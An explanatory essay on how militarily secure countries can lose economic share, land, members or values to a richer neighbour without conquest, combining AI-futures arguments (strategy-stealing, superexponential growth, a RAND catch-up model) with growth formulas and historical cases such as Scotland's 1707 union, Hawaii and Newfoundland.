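# How militarily secure societies can be outgrown, bought out, culturally absorbed or persuaded away

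## What military security protects and what it leaves open

Military security is a country's ability to keep its territory and its government against any armed attack. A country that has it in full can still be weakened peacefully by a richer neighbor. The neighbor's economy may grow until the country's own is insignificant by comparison. Foreign buyers may acquire its farms and companies, its young people may emigrate or marry across the border, and its citizens may adopt the neighbor's views. How much can a country that nobody can invade lose in these ways, and does it lose more if it declines to use the same methods itself?

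Much of the general theory is recent and comes from people who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know whether a group that starts with some share of the world's resources can expect to keep it. Most of their reasoning also applies to ordinary countries.

Two imaginary countries make the question precise. The restrained country, R, chooses not to expand, or not to use some of the ways countries gain influence. The expansionist country, E, tries to increase its share of resources, people or influence, by peaceful means as well as others. At the start, each produces half of their joint output. Neither can use force across their border, but goods, money, films and people can cross it as far as the two governments allow.

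E can gain on R by growing, without anything crossing the border. If E's output rises from 100 to 300 while R's stays at 100, R's share of their combined output falls from a half to a quarter.

E's citizens and companies can also purchase things in R: farms, ports, shares in firms, government bonds. Here R loses ownership. The land stays under R's law and the rent goes abroad. (A bond is a little different, since it gives the buyer a claim on R's future taxes and not on any particular field.)

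R loses its members through absorption. Some people emigrate. Others stay, work in E's language, marry into families from E, and raise children who think of themselves as belonging to E. Much of R's population can be absorbed this way without anyone in either country deciding that R should disappear.

Persuasion means changing what people believe or want by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. R's citizens may keep all their land and still call themselves citizens of R, yet come to want what E wants. R then loses its values. Absorption and persuasion overlap, because someone who changes language often changes opinions too, but either can happen without the other. A family that moves to E and keeps R's religion is no longer a member of R but has kept its values. If a family stays in R but drops the religion after years of broadcasts from E, it has given up some of R's values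 while remaining a member.

Erosion here means any of these losses when it happens without armed conquest. It often happens without a decision by R's government. For example, a government may refuse ever to cede a province while thousands of farmers there sell their farms, each for private reasons.

### Absolute and relative loss

R suffers an absolute loss when it has less of something than before, and a relative loss when its share of a total falls, even if its own amount has stayed the same or risen. When E grows faster, R's loss is purely relative. If R had grown from 100 to 150 while E grew from 100 to 450, R would have been 50% richer, but its share of their combined total would have fallen from half to a quarter.

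Purchase is harder to classify. A farmer in R who sells land receives its price, so on the day of the sale R's wealth changes in make-up but not in total. Whether R is poorer twenty years later depends on what the farmer did with the money and how land prices changed. Membership is easier to classify because members can be counted. Values are not naturally measured in shares, unless one counts how many people in the world hold them.

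People in R often have no reason to mind a relative loss. Those who want safe streets and good schools lose neither when E doubles its output. The loss begins to matter when people compete to buy something in fixed supply, such as land. Once E's citizens are three times as rich as R's, they can outbid R's citizens for houses in R's own capital, turning the relative loss into an absolute loss of ownership. The relative loss also matters if people in R care how the wider world turns out, because a country with a tenth of the world's resources has less influence over that than a country with half.

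### The strategy-stealing argument

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best-known version of a general argument that R, starting with a half, should be able to finish with a half. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was worried about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning things like money or allies that can later be turned to any purpose. The name comes from the theory of board games, where one can sometimes show that the second player has no sure way to win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then copy any winning plan the second player had.

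Applied to R and E, the argument goes like this:

1. R and E compete for shares of influence. The shares add up to one, so whatever share E gains, R loses.
2. The contest is symmetric. The result depends on what each side does and how much it started with, and if the two swapped strategies they would swap results.
3. R can find out how E goes about gaining influence, and can do the same with its own resources.
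4. If R does the same, neither side has an advantage, and R can expect to keep its half.

This rests on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and then receives a share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. They may also depend on a fact that nobody knows in advance, such as where the oil is. The game is symmetric if relabeling the players only relabels the shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random with probabilities they fix beforehand. Taylor showed that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, has a strategy that wins it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The coalition only needs to know the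 probabilities that the other players are using.

The proof has R copy E's strategy. Suppose k = 2 and R and E have 50 players each out of 100. R's players draw their actions from the same probabilities as E's players. The two groups then differ only in their labels, so on average they receive equal shares, and since the shares add up to one, each gets a half. With k = 100, a coalition of 99 players facing a single opponent splits into 99 groups of one, each of which copies the opponent, so the opponent gets a hundredth on average. Because the groups copy independently, the large coalition needs no more coordination than its opponent has.

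The theorem guarantees R nothing if R's share is below one half. Taylor gives a game in which every player picks a number and the whole prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a number drawn at random between 1 and 1,000, they can expect more than 99.9 percent of the prize, and knowing how the number was drawn does not help the other 49. Real competition between countries is rarely that lopsided, but a country with 49 percent still cannot rely on the theorem. A country somewhat above half does not get a guarantee in proportion to its size either. A reader pointed out in reply to Taylor that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds can get no more than half.

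Taylor also raises a difficulty about what copying means. In the model, an action is the same whoever takes it, but in the world the right action depends on the actor's circumstances. If E grew rich by running a deep-water harbor and R has no coast, R has to work out what the equivalent of E's strategy is for a landlocked country, and there may be no good answer. Christiano himself, replying to the critic Wei Dai in the discussion under his post, described the assumption as something one would assume for the purpose of an argument, not as an established fact about competition.

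### What restraint changes

Taylor's theorem shows that R has a strategy that preserves its half. Restraint means choosing a different strategy, which may not preserve it. Suppose the two countries compete for customers in a third country, and the customers divide in proportion to what each side spends on winning them. If both spend 40, each gets half. If E spends 40 and R spends only 10 because it finds the competition distasteful, R gets a fifth, even though it could have matched E's spending.

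In the same discussion, Christiano considered people who behave rather like R. They might opt out of the competition, so that competitors make up a larger share of those who influence the future. He worried more that they might hand their resources to a competitor because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A country that only opts out loses share as E grows but keeps what it has. If R sells its land or adopts E's aims, it transfers something it already had, which adds to what E gains through its own efforts.

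In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith collected reasons a group might decline to copy a strategy that works. The group may have rules against lying or cheating that its rival lacks. The winning strategy may cause suffering that the group minds and the rival doesn't. The group may want to stop and think while the rival presses on. All of these are restraint in the proper sense, and R could drop any of them at will. Carlsmith also lists disadvantages that R could not drop at will, such as having frail people to protect or (a disputed case) holding values that are harder to persuade people of than the rival's.

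Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so would gain from an agreement, however hard it is to reach. R and E might be in that position if each paid for propaganda that merely cancelled out the other's. But if E wants expansion for its own sake, an agreement to stop expanding denies E what it wants. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust-like" value system that cares only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. It might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, which nobody with another use for the galaxy would do. Most expansionist neighbors presumably also want wealth, safety or prestige, and R can bargain over those.

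R could give up its restraint and keep pace, but it might have to sacrifice some of its values to do so. In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe generalizes the well-known point that developers racing to build a powerful technology are tempted to cut corners on safety. He argues that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice that value. He mentions privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as possible present-day examples under global economic competition. In the long run, he writes, competition could favor the spread of countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values. Dafoe calls this value erosion. It is narrower than erosion in general, and it differs from persuasion because R gives up its own values to keep its share, without anyone in E having to change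 anyone's mind.

Dafoe sketches value erosion in one paragraph of an essay on research priorities, and his examples are suggestions without measurements. His argument requires that keeping the value lowers a society's performance and that falling behind hurts it. A country that its neighbors might invade can be conquered if it falls behind, so almost any sacrifice will look worth making. R does not face that threat and can stay poorer than E for as long as its citizens put up with it. It still faces milder pressure from workers who leave for higher wages and owners who get better offers from abroad, and whether its citizens will put up with being poorer depends partly on what E persuades them to want. So military security should weaken value erosion a good deal, though it does not remove it.

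### Defense-dominance and lasting distributions

A domain is offense-dominant when an attacker can cause a lasting change with fewer resources than the defender needs to prevent or reverse it, and defense-dominant when the opposite is true. Graffiti on bare brick is offense-dominant because a teenager can spray-paint a wall in two minutes, while the owner needs an afternoon to scrub it clean. If a cheap varnish lets the owner wipe the paint off in a few seconds, the wall becomes defense-dominant. R's border is defense-dominant by assumption, but its land market, schools and public opinion may not be, because the effort needed to make or undo a change is quite different there.

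The philosopher William MacAskill argues that the world could one day settle into a fixed division of resources because of defense-dominance, in which territory and power are much easier to defend than to conquer. Periods of defense-dominance have so far been temporary, as attackers eventually found an answer to castles and trenches. But in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill suggests that very advanced technology could make the advantage permanent. Conquest would then stop redrawing the map, and the initial distribution of resources "could persist indefinitely". His main example is the settlement of space. If each star system is easy to defend, whoever gets it first can hold it for good, so the outcome would depend heavily on the rule for the first division. Under "finders keepers" the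 groups that are most powerful at the time of settlement would win, and in an auction the richest would. Under either rule, a group that had fallen behind others by then could stay behind permanently.

MacAskill's argument best fits a world where nearly every possible technology has been discovered and output depends mostly on how much territory and energy a country controls. Before that point, countries' shares of world output can change even if their borders don't. Two countries with equal territory stay equal in output only while they grow at the same rate, and if growth is superexponential, with larger economies growing faster, even a small lead widens, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains.

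He also leaves room for owners to trade star systems or give them away after the first division, but thinks the final allocation would still depend heavily on the starting point. That is probably right, but R could still lose most of its share. Suppose R begins with half of the star systems and sells most of them to E over some centuries, until it holds a tenth of the total. The outcome still depends on the starting point, because R had systems to sell and was paid for them.

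Even if E cannot take R's territory by force, R's citizens can change their minds about what it is for and give it to E, unless their values are fixed. MacAskill discusses ways people might one day fix their own values or those of their descendants, for instance by deliberately making a conviction unshakable.

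## Being outgrown by a faster-growing neighbor

The simplest way for R to lose its place is to grow more slowly than E. Suppose the two start with the same output, Y0, and that R's output grows at a steady yearly rate gR while E's grows at gE. After t years R produces Y0·e^(gR·t) and E produces Y0·e^(gE·t). R's share, s, is its own output divided by the sum of the two. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by R's output gives

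s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((gE − gR)t))

The starting output has dropped out, leaving only the gap between the growth rates. R loses share exactly as fast when it grows at 1% and E at 3% as when it grows at 8% and E at 10%.

If E grows at 3% a year and R at 1%, the gap multiplied by 100 years is 2. Since e² is about 7.4, R holds 1/8.4 of their combined output after a century, or about 12%, and about 2% after two centuries. R's own output still grows 2.7 times in the first century and 7.4 times over both. People in R might notice nothing wrong unless they compare this with E's output, which grows twentyfold in the first century alone.

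A quick way to do this in one's head is to watch the ratio of E's output to R's. With a gap of two points it doubles about every 35 years, so R's share goes from a half to a third, then a fifth, then a ninth. Unequal starts only change the ratio from which the doubling begins. A gap of half a point is much gentler and leaves R with 38% after a century. (Output also grows with the number of workers, so a closed community with large families can gain share without anyone in it getting richer.)

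The formula's weak point is its assumption that the growth gap lasts. A country that falls behind can copy what the leader has invented, which is usually easier than inventing it. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the last 25 years. A two-point gap that holds for two centuries would be unusual, but some argue that AI could widen the gap.

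### Growth that speeds up with size

In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson writes that countries in recent history have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. He expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots able to take over both mental and physical work. A country that gets richer today can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI, it could spend its output on more AI workers, whose added output would pay for still more.

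In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output: it equals kY, for some constant k. The yearly increase in output is then kY², which leads to the formula Davidson uses in his charts:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

As kY0t approaches 1, output goes to infinity, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe a period of growth before physical limits take over. Suppose E starts at 60 and R at 40, with k = 1/6000, and neither trades with or copies from the other.

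| Year | E's output | E's growth rate | R's output | R's growth rate | R's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 1% | 40 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 50 | 120 | 2% | 60 | 1% | 33% |
| 90 | 600 | 10% | 100 | 1.7% | 14% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100% | 118 | 2% | 2% |

R follows the same path as E, 50 years behind, so it reaches E's starting point of 60 in year 50. The delay matters little while growth is slow, but by year 99 it makes E 50 times as large as R. In a similar example from Davidson, a leader whose economy is 50% bigger is 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both countries later reach the point where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their joint output.

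Davidson concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up this much. The introduction to *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu's debate on the same question, also describes many economists as doubtful. The Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates, mostly over ten years, that AI will raise the level of output by about 1% to 45%. Gains of that size would have little effect on R's share of its joint output with E. If E alone gained 7%, which is what Goldman Sachs expects for the world as a whole, R's share would slip from 50% to 48%. If E alone gained 45%, R would still have 41%.

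But all of those estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human work. For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows by about 45% a year. If E grew at that rate for ten years while R grew at 3%, R's share of their combined output would fall from half to about 3%. So the disagreement is mostly about whether AI will replace people completely, and how soon growth would take off afterward.

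### Trade, chips and copying

One of Davidson's four objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so larger trading blocs, rather than larger countries, grow faster. In the example above, E looks safe with an output of 60 against R's 40. Suppose a third country with an output of 30 trades freely with R, and both close their markets to E. Their bloc starts at 70 and outgrows E from the first day. By year 80 it produces 1,050 against E's 300. R can defend itself this way without expanding, provided other countries will join its bloc.

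Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, and he doubts that it could bargain its way up from there, because if talks broke down, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Its lead in AI might take it past half. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain would take the US to about 70%. This precedent is rather weak, because Britain started from almost nothing, took four centuries and still ended with only 8%. Davidson's case for blocs is stronger, since the US, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

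Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The supply chain for computer chips runs through many countries, and to produce chips alone the US would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of total output would keep that share, so it would still win in the end. It might also threaten a break to get a trade deal that lets it pull ahead, or loosen its ties gradually. He thinks a leader might well accept the loss from a sudden break because growth would be so fast by then. An economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months. At today's 3% growth, recovery would take 37 years, so this reply only works once growth has taken off.

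The objection that troubles him most is that countries can copy each other's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the US in the twentieth century by adopting what others had developed. His recent example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose developers copied and improved on the training methods of US companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph relating performance to computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. Countries can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

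To stop this, the leading country's government would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales. Each sale makes both the seller and the buyer richer but also teaches the buyer's country something, which neither company takes into account. A government would block the sale if it cared more about having the largest share of the world than about making its country as rich as possible in the short term. Davidson doubts that the US in its present form would block such sales, because its companies compete with one another and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He can imagine it if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the economy, or if the US and its allies extended their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

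He also gives a reason to expect large-scale copying. AI would supply a great deal of thinking, but that thinking needs workers, machines and raw materials to be useful, and most of these are outside the US. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. The AI would tell German workers how to build better robots, those robots would build the next generation, and the new industry would grow in Germany. So R can decline to build advanced AI itself and still keep up, as long as it has factories and E's companies are allowed to sell to it. R is less certain to keep the profits, because a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and might eventually buy the factories as well.

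The last objection is that a group that excludes others once could later exclude some of its own members. If 100 people each control an equal part of the world economy, 51 of them can trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same, then 14 of the 26, and so on until two are left. Anyone invited into the first 51 may refuse for fear of the later rounds. Davidson thinks this fear might not hold a bloc back if its members share an ideology that gives them no reason to split again. The objection is also weak within one country, whose government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

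### Unclaimed resources

Davidson also makes an argument that doesn't depend on growth speeding up with size. A country could use a temporary lead to claim resources nobody owns yet, such as the high seas and, above all, the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would control nearly all the energy in the solar system.

He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take 90% of these resources or only 60%. Winner-takes-all claims would increase the leader's share, while proportional claims would make existing shares permanent, as in MacAskill's division of the star systems. Without any claims, a country that has outgrown the world eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and the others catch up. In the example with 60 and 40, R's share would then recover from its low of 14% in year 90. If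 the two countries instead divide space in proportion to output in year 90, R permanently gets a seventh. If they had divided it at the start, R would have received two fifths. A country that expects to grow slowly therefore does better to settle the rules for unclaimed resources while it is still large.

### Would the followers catch up?

Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort or whether the effort would work. A company might be better at stopping the spread, since it is easier to coordinate than a country, but he thinks it unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a nine-month lead and $1 trillion of machinery would have to double its machinery every month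 to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

In published replies to Forethought, some readers called this too cautious. One argued that if an AI-run economy develops technology a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to take apart and copy a new product, and by then it will be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would hold the secrets and few human employees would be left to bribe. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of a few years, or perhaps a few months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

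Davidson answered that foreign engineers would also have AI, which should speed up reverse engineering at least as much as original design. He added that most technology spreads through ordinary sales and publications, so the end of spying would change little. The reader replied that AI six months behind the leader's would be hopelessly slow during such a rapid advance. Davidson granted that this was plausible, but expected software progress to run out eventually, after which Germany would have equally good AI and might have years to catch up in robots and factories. He also pointed out that the new robots would be built on European soil. The reader answered that European colonizers likewise built factories, mines and railroads on other people's land. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but noted that Germany could tax whatever American companies produced in Germany. The reader agreed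 that this would raise a good deal of money if the leading country allowed it, but doubted that it would buy much of outer space, since whoever built the spacecraft would decide who owned what there.

The disagreement comes down to how fast a lead leaks away compared with how fast it reinforces itself. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models this with two blocs, a leader with a head start of 3 to 24 months and a follower. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely, at strength a, and better AI leads to wider use, at strength b. The technological lead leaks to the follower at rate c, and the lead in use fades at rate d. When neither bloc is short of hardware and AI doesn't improve itself, the lead grows if a × b is greater than c × d. For example, if c and d are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. The gap then widens if a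 and b are both 0.9, since their product is 0.81, but the follower catches up if they are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01.

Sytsma ran this model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

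Half of the runs ended in a hundredfold gap, and 96% of those involved AI that speeds up its own improvement. These results depend heavily on the inputs Sytsma chose. One parameter determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself or leaks away, and Sytsma sampled it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, so most of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the outset. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap is therefore not an estimate of how likely such a gap is, and Sytsma doesn't present it as one.

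The model is more useful for studying what the follower can do. Once the leader was five times richer, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its investment in hardware. Strong versions of these measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where AI was not improving itself. Where AI was improving itself, they worked in 12% of cases, or about a quarter if the follower acted early. Only limiting the leader's sales in other countries did much worse. R could take these economic measures without conquering anyone, but they are still attempts to hold E back, and a restrained country might refuse to use them.

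### When a smaller share does harm

Sytsma notes that economic dominance of this kind doesn't by itself let the leader force anyone to do anything, and Sytsma doesn't judge whether it is good or bad. R may be content even if its neighbor is a hundred times richer. Whether a falling share hurts R depends on what R wants and what it still has to get from others.

Being outgrown does harm when something is still up for division and the larger party gets more of it. Space is the main example, but seabed minerals and radio frequencies are others. The gap doesn't have to be extreme. Sytsma calculates that if a leader with 100 times the follower's income invests a tenth of that income in hardware, the follower would have to give up ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. The follower then can't get any resource that goes to whoever can build fastest.

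A smaller share also weakens R in negotiations. Suppose that in year 99 of the example, trade between R and E is worth 30 a year to each of them. That is a quarter of R's output and half a percent of E's. E would lose little by ending the trade, so R would have to accept most of what E asks for. A small country that makes something nobody else can, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines, can get much better terms than its size would suggest for as long as its monopoly lasts.

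R is harmed in a different way if its citizens care about the future as a whole, since their influence over it shrinks with R's share. But even for them, R's share may not be quite the right measure. If they only want R to do as much good as it can, R's growing output serves them well and E's is irrelevant. If they think that what E does with its wealth is terrible, E's growth is bad for them even when R grows just as fast.

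If R's citizens only want to live well by their own standards, E's growth does them no harm until E's buyers start to outbid them at home. They may gain from medicines and machines that E invents.

### Europe and Britain

Many countries have lost ground without losing a war. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. By the ratio method, the rest of the world grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the EU over that period, close to the two-point gap in the first example. The Council says the share fell because emerging markets grew fast and because Germany and many other EU countries grew more slowly than other rich countries.

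Britain's share of world output fell over a longer period, from 8% in 1900 to about 3% today, according to Forethought. The two figures may not come from the same series, but if they are comparable, the rest of the world outgrew Britain by about 0.8 percentage points a year. Britain had outgrown the rest of the world somewhat more slowly, by about half a point a year, while its share was rising.

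Britain has not been conquered since 1900, and its people are far richer than they were then, but it has lost its position as the leading world power. It is hard to say how much of that loss came from slow growth, because in the same period Britain also fought two world wars and gave up an empire that had rested on conquest. A Briton of 1900 would be dismayed or delighted by the result, depending on whether they cared more about the country's influence or about clean water and schooling.

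Both declines were slow enough for people to adjust over a lifetime. In the table above, R's share falls much faster at the end, from 14% to 2% in nine years. If growth comes to depend on AI as Davidson describes, Europe would start from behind. Between 2013 and 2024, the Council reports, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and roughly $50 billion in all EU countries combined.

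## Being bought out: land, debt, trade dependence and political consent

A neighbor that has grown richer than R can spend its money inside R. A buyout happens when control over something in R passes to E through transactions the sellers accept. The seller may be a farmer with a field, a government with a port, or a parliament with the power to make laws. Control can pass without ownership. A 99-year lease gives the tenant most of what a sale would, and a lender gains control when the borrower must accept conditions to get another loan. If the seller signs because soldiers are standing outside, the deal counts as conquest, even if the paperwork is in order. Whether a sale that pleases every seller is a loss depends on which changes of values count as losses. But a society can also sell something nearly all its members would have preferred to keep.

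### Selling one household at a time

Suppose R has 1,000 households, each with a plot of land, and E's buyers offer each household a price that leaves it 10 better off than keeping the plot. Each sale also makes every household in R, including the seller, 0.02 worse off, perhaps because the new owner lives abroad and doesn't help maintain the dikes. Selling therefore leaves a household 9.98 better off than not selling, whatever the others do, so all 1,000 sell. Each has then gained 10 and lost 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, which leaves it 10 worse off than if nobody had sold.

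Suppose each of 1,000 households can sell its land to outsiders for a gain of 10, and each sale does 20 of damage shared equally among all the households. The seller bears only 0.02 of the damage from its own sale. A household that refuses while the other 999 sell still loses 19.98 and earns nothing. The harm is also hard to see at first, because everyone who has sold is still ahead until the 500th sale, and the complaints come from neighbors who haven't sold.

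The buyer, E, has a reason to deal with households separately. To get all of them to agree at once, E would have to leave each one more than 20 better off on its own sale, or more than 20,000 in total. If E approaches them one by one, each will sell for any gain above 0.02, or about 20 across all households.

A law against selling to foreigners solves the problem, and in the example all 1,000 households would vote for it. But this depends on each sale costing every household 0.02, a figure nobody can measure well in practice. If the cost were only 0.005, selling out would leave every household 5 better off, and the law would prevent that gain. A tax of 20 on each sale would be less restrictive than a ban, because buyers who valued the land enough to cover the harm could still buy it.

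In the United States, the Dawes Act of 1887 divided land that Native American tribes had held in common into family plots, which the owners could eventually sell, and opened much of the rest to settlers. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934, when Congress ended the policy and made the remaining land very hard to sell. The losses then largely stopped. This is imperfect evidence that restricting sales protects land, because the government itself disposed of much of the land as "surplus" and the tribes were in no position to refuse. The restrictions also make borrowing harder, since banks are reluctant to lend against land they can't seize.

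The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking province of Finland with about 30,000 people, have restricted land purchases by outsiders since the 1920s. A buyer today generally needs a kind of regional citizenship, which requires five years of residence and adequate Swedish. A century later the islands are still overwhelmingly Swedish-speaking, though having their own parliament and schools has also helped.

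### Hirschman on trade as power

E can gain a hold over R just by buying its exports. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes two ways in which trade makes a country powerful. Through the supply effect, imports give it more of what it needs to fight or hold out, such as oil or metals that it can stockpile. The influence effect comes from the power to stop trading. If a break would hurt R badly, R will be inclined to do E favors, often without being threatened.

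The influence effect works even if R's border is perfectly secure. Its strength depends on how much R gains from the trade, how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade stopped, and how strong a lobby the trade has created inside R. Exporters who depend on customers in E will argue for good relations with E at every election.

A small economy nearly always depends more on a large trading partner than the partner depends on it, because the same trade is a larger share of the smaller economy, as it was for R in year 99 of the growth example. One of Hirschman's examples was Bulgaria, which did more than half of its trade with Germany in 1938, while that trade made up between 1% and 2% of Germany's. Germany also paid high prices for farm goods that the countries of southeastern Europe couldn't easily sell elsewhere, so they had more to lose from a quarrel with Germany.

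The obvious defense is to spread trade over many partners. Hirschman devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was, and competition authorities still use a version of it to measure market concentration. He later thought he had missed something, and in a 1978 article, "Beyond Asymmetry", he argued that a dependent country pays close attention to the relationship while the dominant one is busy elsewhere. The small country may therefore try harder to escape the relationship than the large one does to preserve it.

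### Scotland, 1707

Scotland and England had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. Historians estimate that by 1700 England took about half of Scotland's exports. Between 1698 and 1700 the Company of Scotland tried and failed to found a trading colony at Darien, on the isthmus of Panama, and its investors lost perhaps a quarter of Scotland's liquid capital. King William had forbidden the English colonies to help the settlers.

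In 1705 the English parliament passed the Alien Act, which threatened to treat Scots as foreigners and ban imports of their linen, cattle and coal unless Scotland opened talks on a union or accepted England's choice of the next monarch. Talks followed, and England repealed the act before the sanctions began. Under the resulting treaty, Scotland gave up its parliament in exchange for 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, some seats in the House of Lords, and free trade with England and its colonies. It also received £398,085 10s, known as the Equivalent. Officially this compensated Scots for taking on a share of England's national debt, but more than half went to the investors and creditors of the Company of Scotland. The investors got their capital back with 5% interest.

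The Squadrone Volante, a party of about two dozen members, held the balance in the Scottish parliament, and several of them had lost money on Darien. Parliament ratified the treaty by about 110 votes to fewer than 70, so it would have failed if the Squadrone had voted against it.

The English treasury also secretly sent £20,000, which ministers distributed among Scottish politicians as arrears of salary. George Lockhart, who had opposed the union in parliament, published the list of recipients and treated the payments as bribes. In the 1960s the historian William Ferguson largely agreed. Christopher Whatley disagreed in *The Scots and the Union* (2006), arguing that many supporters had wanted a union for years for religious and political reasons. One recipient, the Duke of Atholl, took £1,000 and voted against the union. Nobody knows how many votes the secret money changed. The open payment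 probably mattered more, because it was twenty times as large and much of it went to people who had lost their savings.

Ordinary Scots had no vote on the treaty of union. Crowds rioted in Edinburgh and Glasgow, and many towns and parishes petitioned against the treaty, while almost none petitioned for it. England also moved troops toward the border, so there was some threat of force. Refusal failed partly because only a couple of hundred men had the right to refuse, few enough for a buyer to reward individually. Those men did secure guarantees for Scotland's courts, law and church, but the Scots could not easily leave the union afterwards. In 1713 a motion to dissolve it failed by four votes in the House of Lords, where they were now a small minority.

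### Hawaii, 1875 to 1898

Hawaii's dependence on the United States began with a favorable treaty in 1875, which let Hawaiian sugar enter the US duty-free. In return, the kingdom promised not to lease or cede any port or territory to another power. By 1890 sugar exports had risen about tenfold, and nearly all of them went to the US. The planters, most of them of American or European descent, became the kind of lobby that Hirschman would later describe. An 1850 law had allowed foreigners to buy land outright, and they had bought a great deal.

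In 1887 a group of businessmen and lawyers, backed by a militia of mostly foreign residents, forced King Kalākaua to sign a constitution that took away most of his power. It let American and European residents vote without becoming citizens and shut most Native Hawaiians out of elections for the upper house. That same year the kingdom renewed the sugar treaty and gave the US exclusive use of Pearl Harbor. In 1890 Congress removed the sugar duty for every country, which ended Hawaii's advantage. Annexation would have made Hawaiian sugar a domestic product in the US, but some planters opposed it because US law would have ended their contract labor system.

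On January 16, 1893, the American envoy had 162 sailors and marines land in Honolulu. The next day a committee made up mainly of American and European residents deposed Queen Liliʻuokalani, who yielded under protest to what she called the superior force of the United States. The kingdom had sold the United States influence through the sugar treaty, but it did not consent to the overthrow. A Hawaii able to defend itself would still have depended on American sugar buyers in 1893, but it could probably have kept its queen.

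Collective refusal worked once, in 1897, when more than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation, out of a Native Hawaiian population of about 40,000, and supporters of the annexation treaty could not get the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate. The following year, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed the islands without a vote by Hawaiians, using a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house.

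### Newfoundland, 1933 to 1949

Newfoundland gave up its independence without any armed force. In the early 1930s it was a self-governing dominion like Canada, with fewer than 300,000 people and about $100 million of debt, much of it from building a railway and fighting in the First World War. When fish prices collapsed, interest took well over half the government's revenue. The prime minister proposed a partial default, and Britain objected. In 1933 a British royal commission recommended that Newfoundland suspend self-government until it could support itself again, and that Britain take responsibility for its finances. The legislature agreed. From 1934 a governor and six appointed commissioners, three of them British, ran the country.

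Once Britain was in charge, it did reschedule the debt, at lower interest. Newfoundland could perhaps have reduced its payments itself by defaulting, as many Latin American governments did in those years, and kept its parliament. Default is a defense for a militarily secure country, because creditors can refuse it new loans but can't collect by force.

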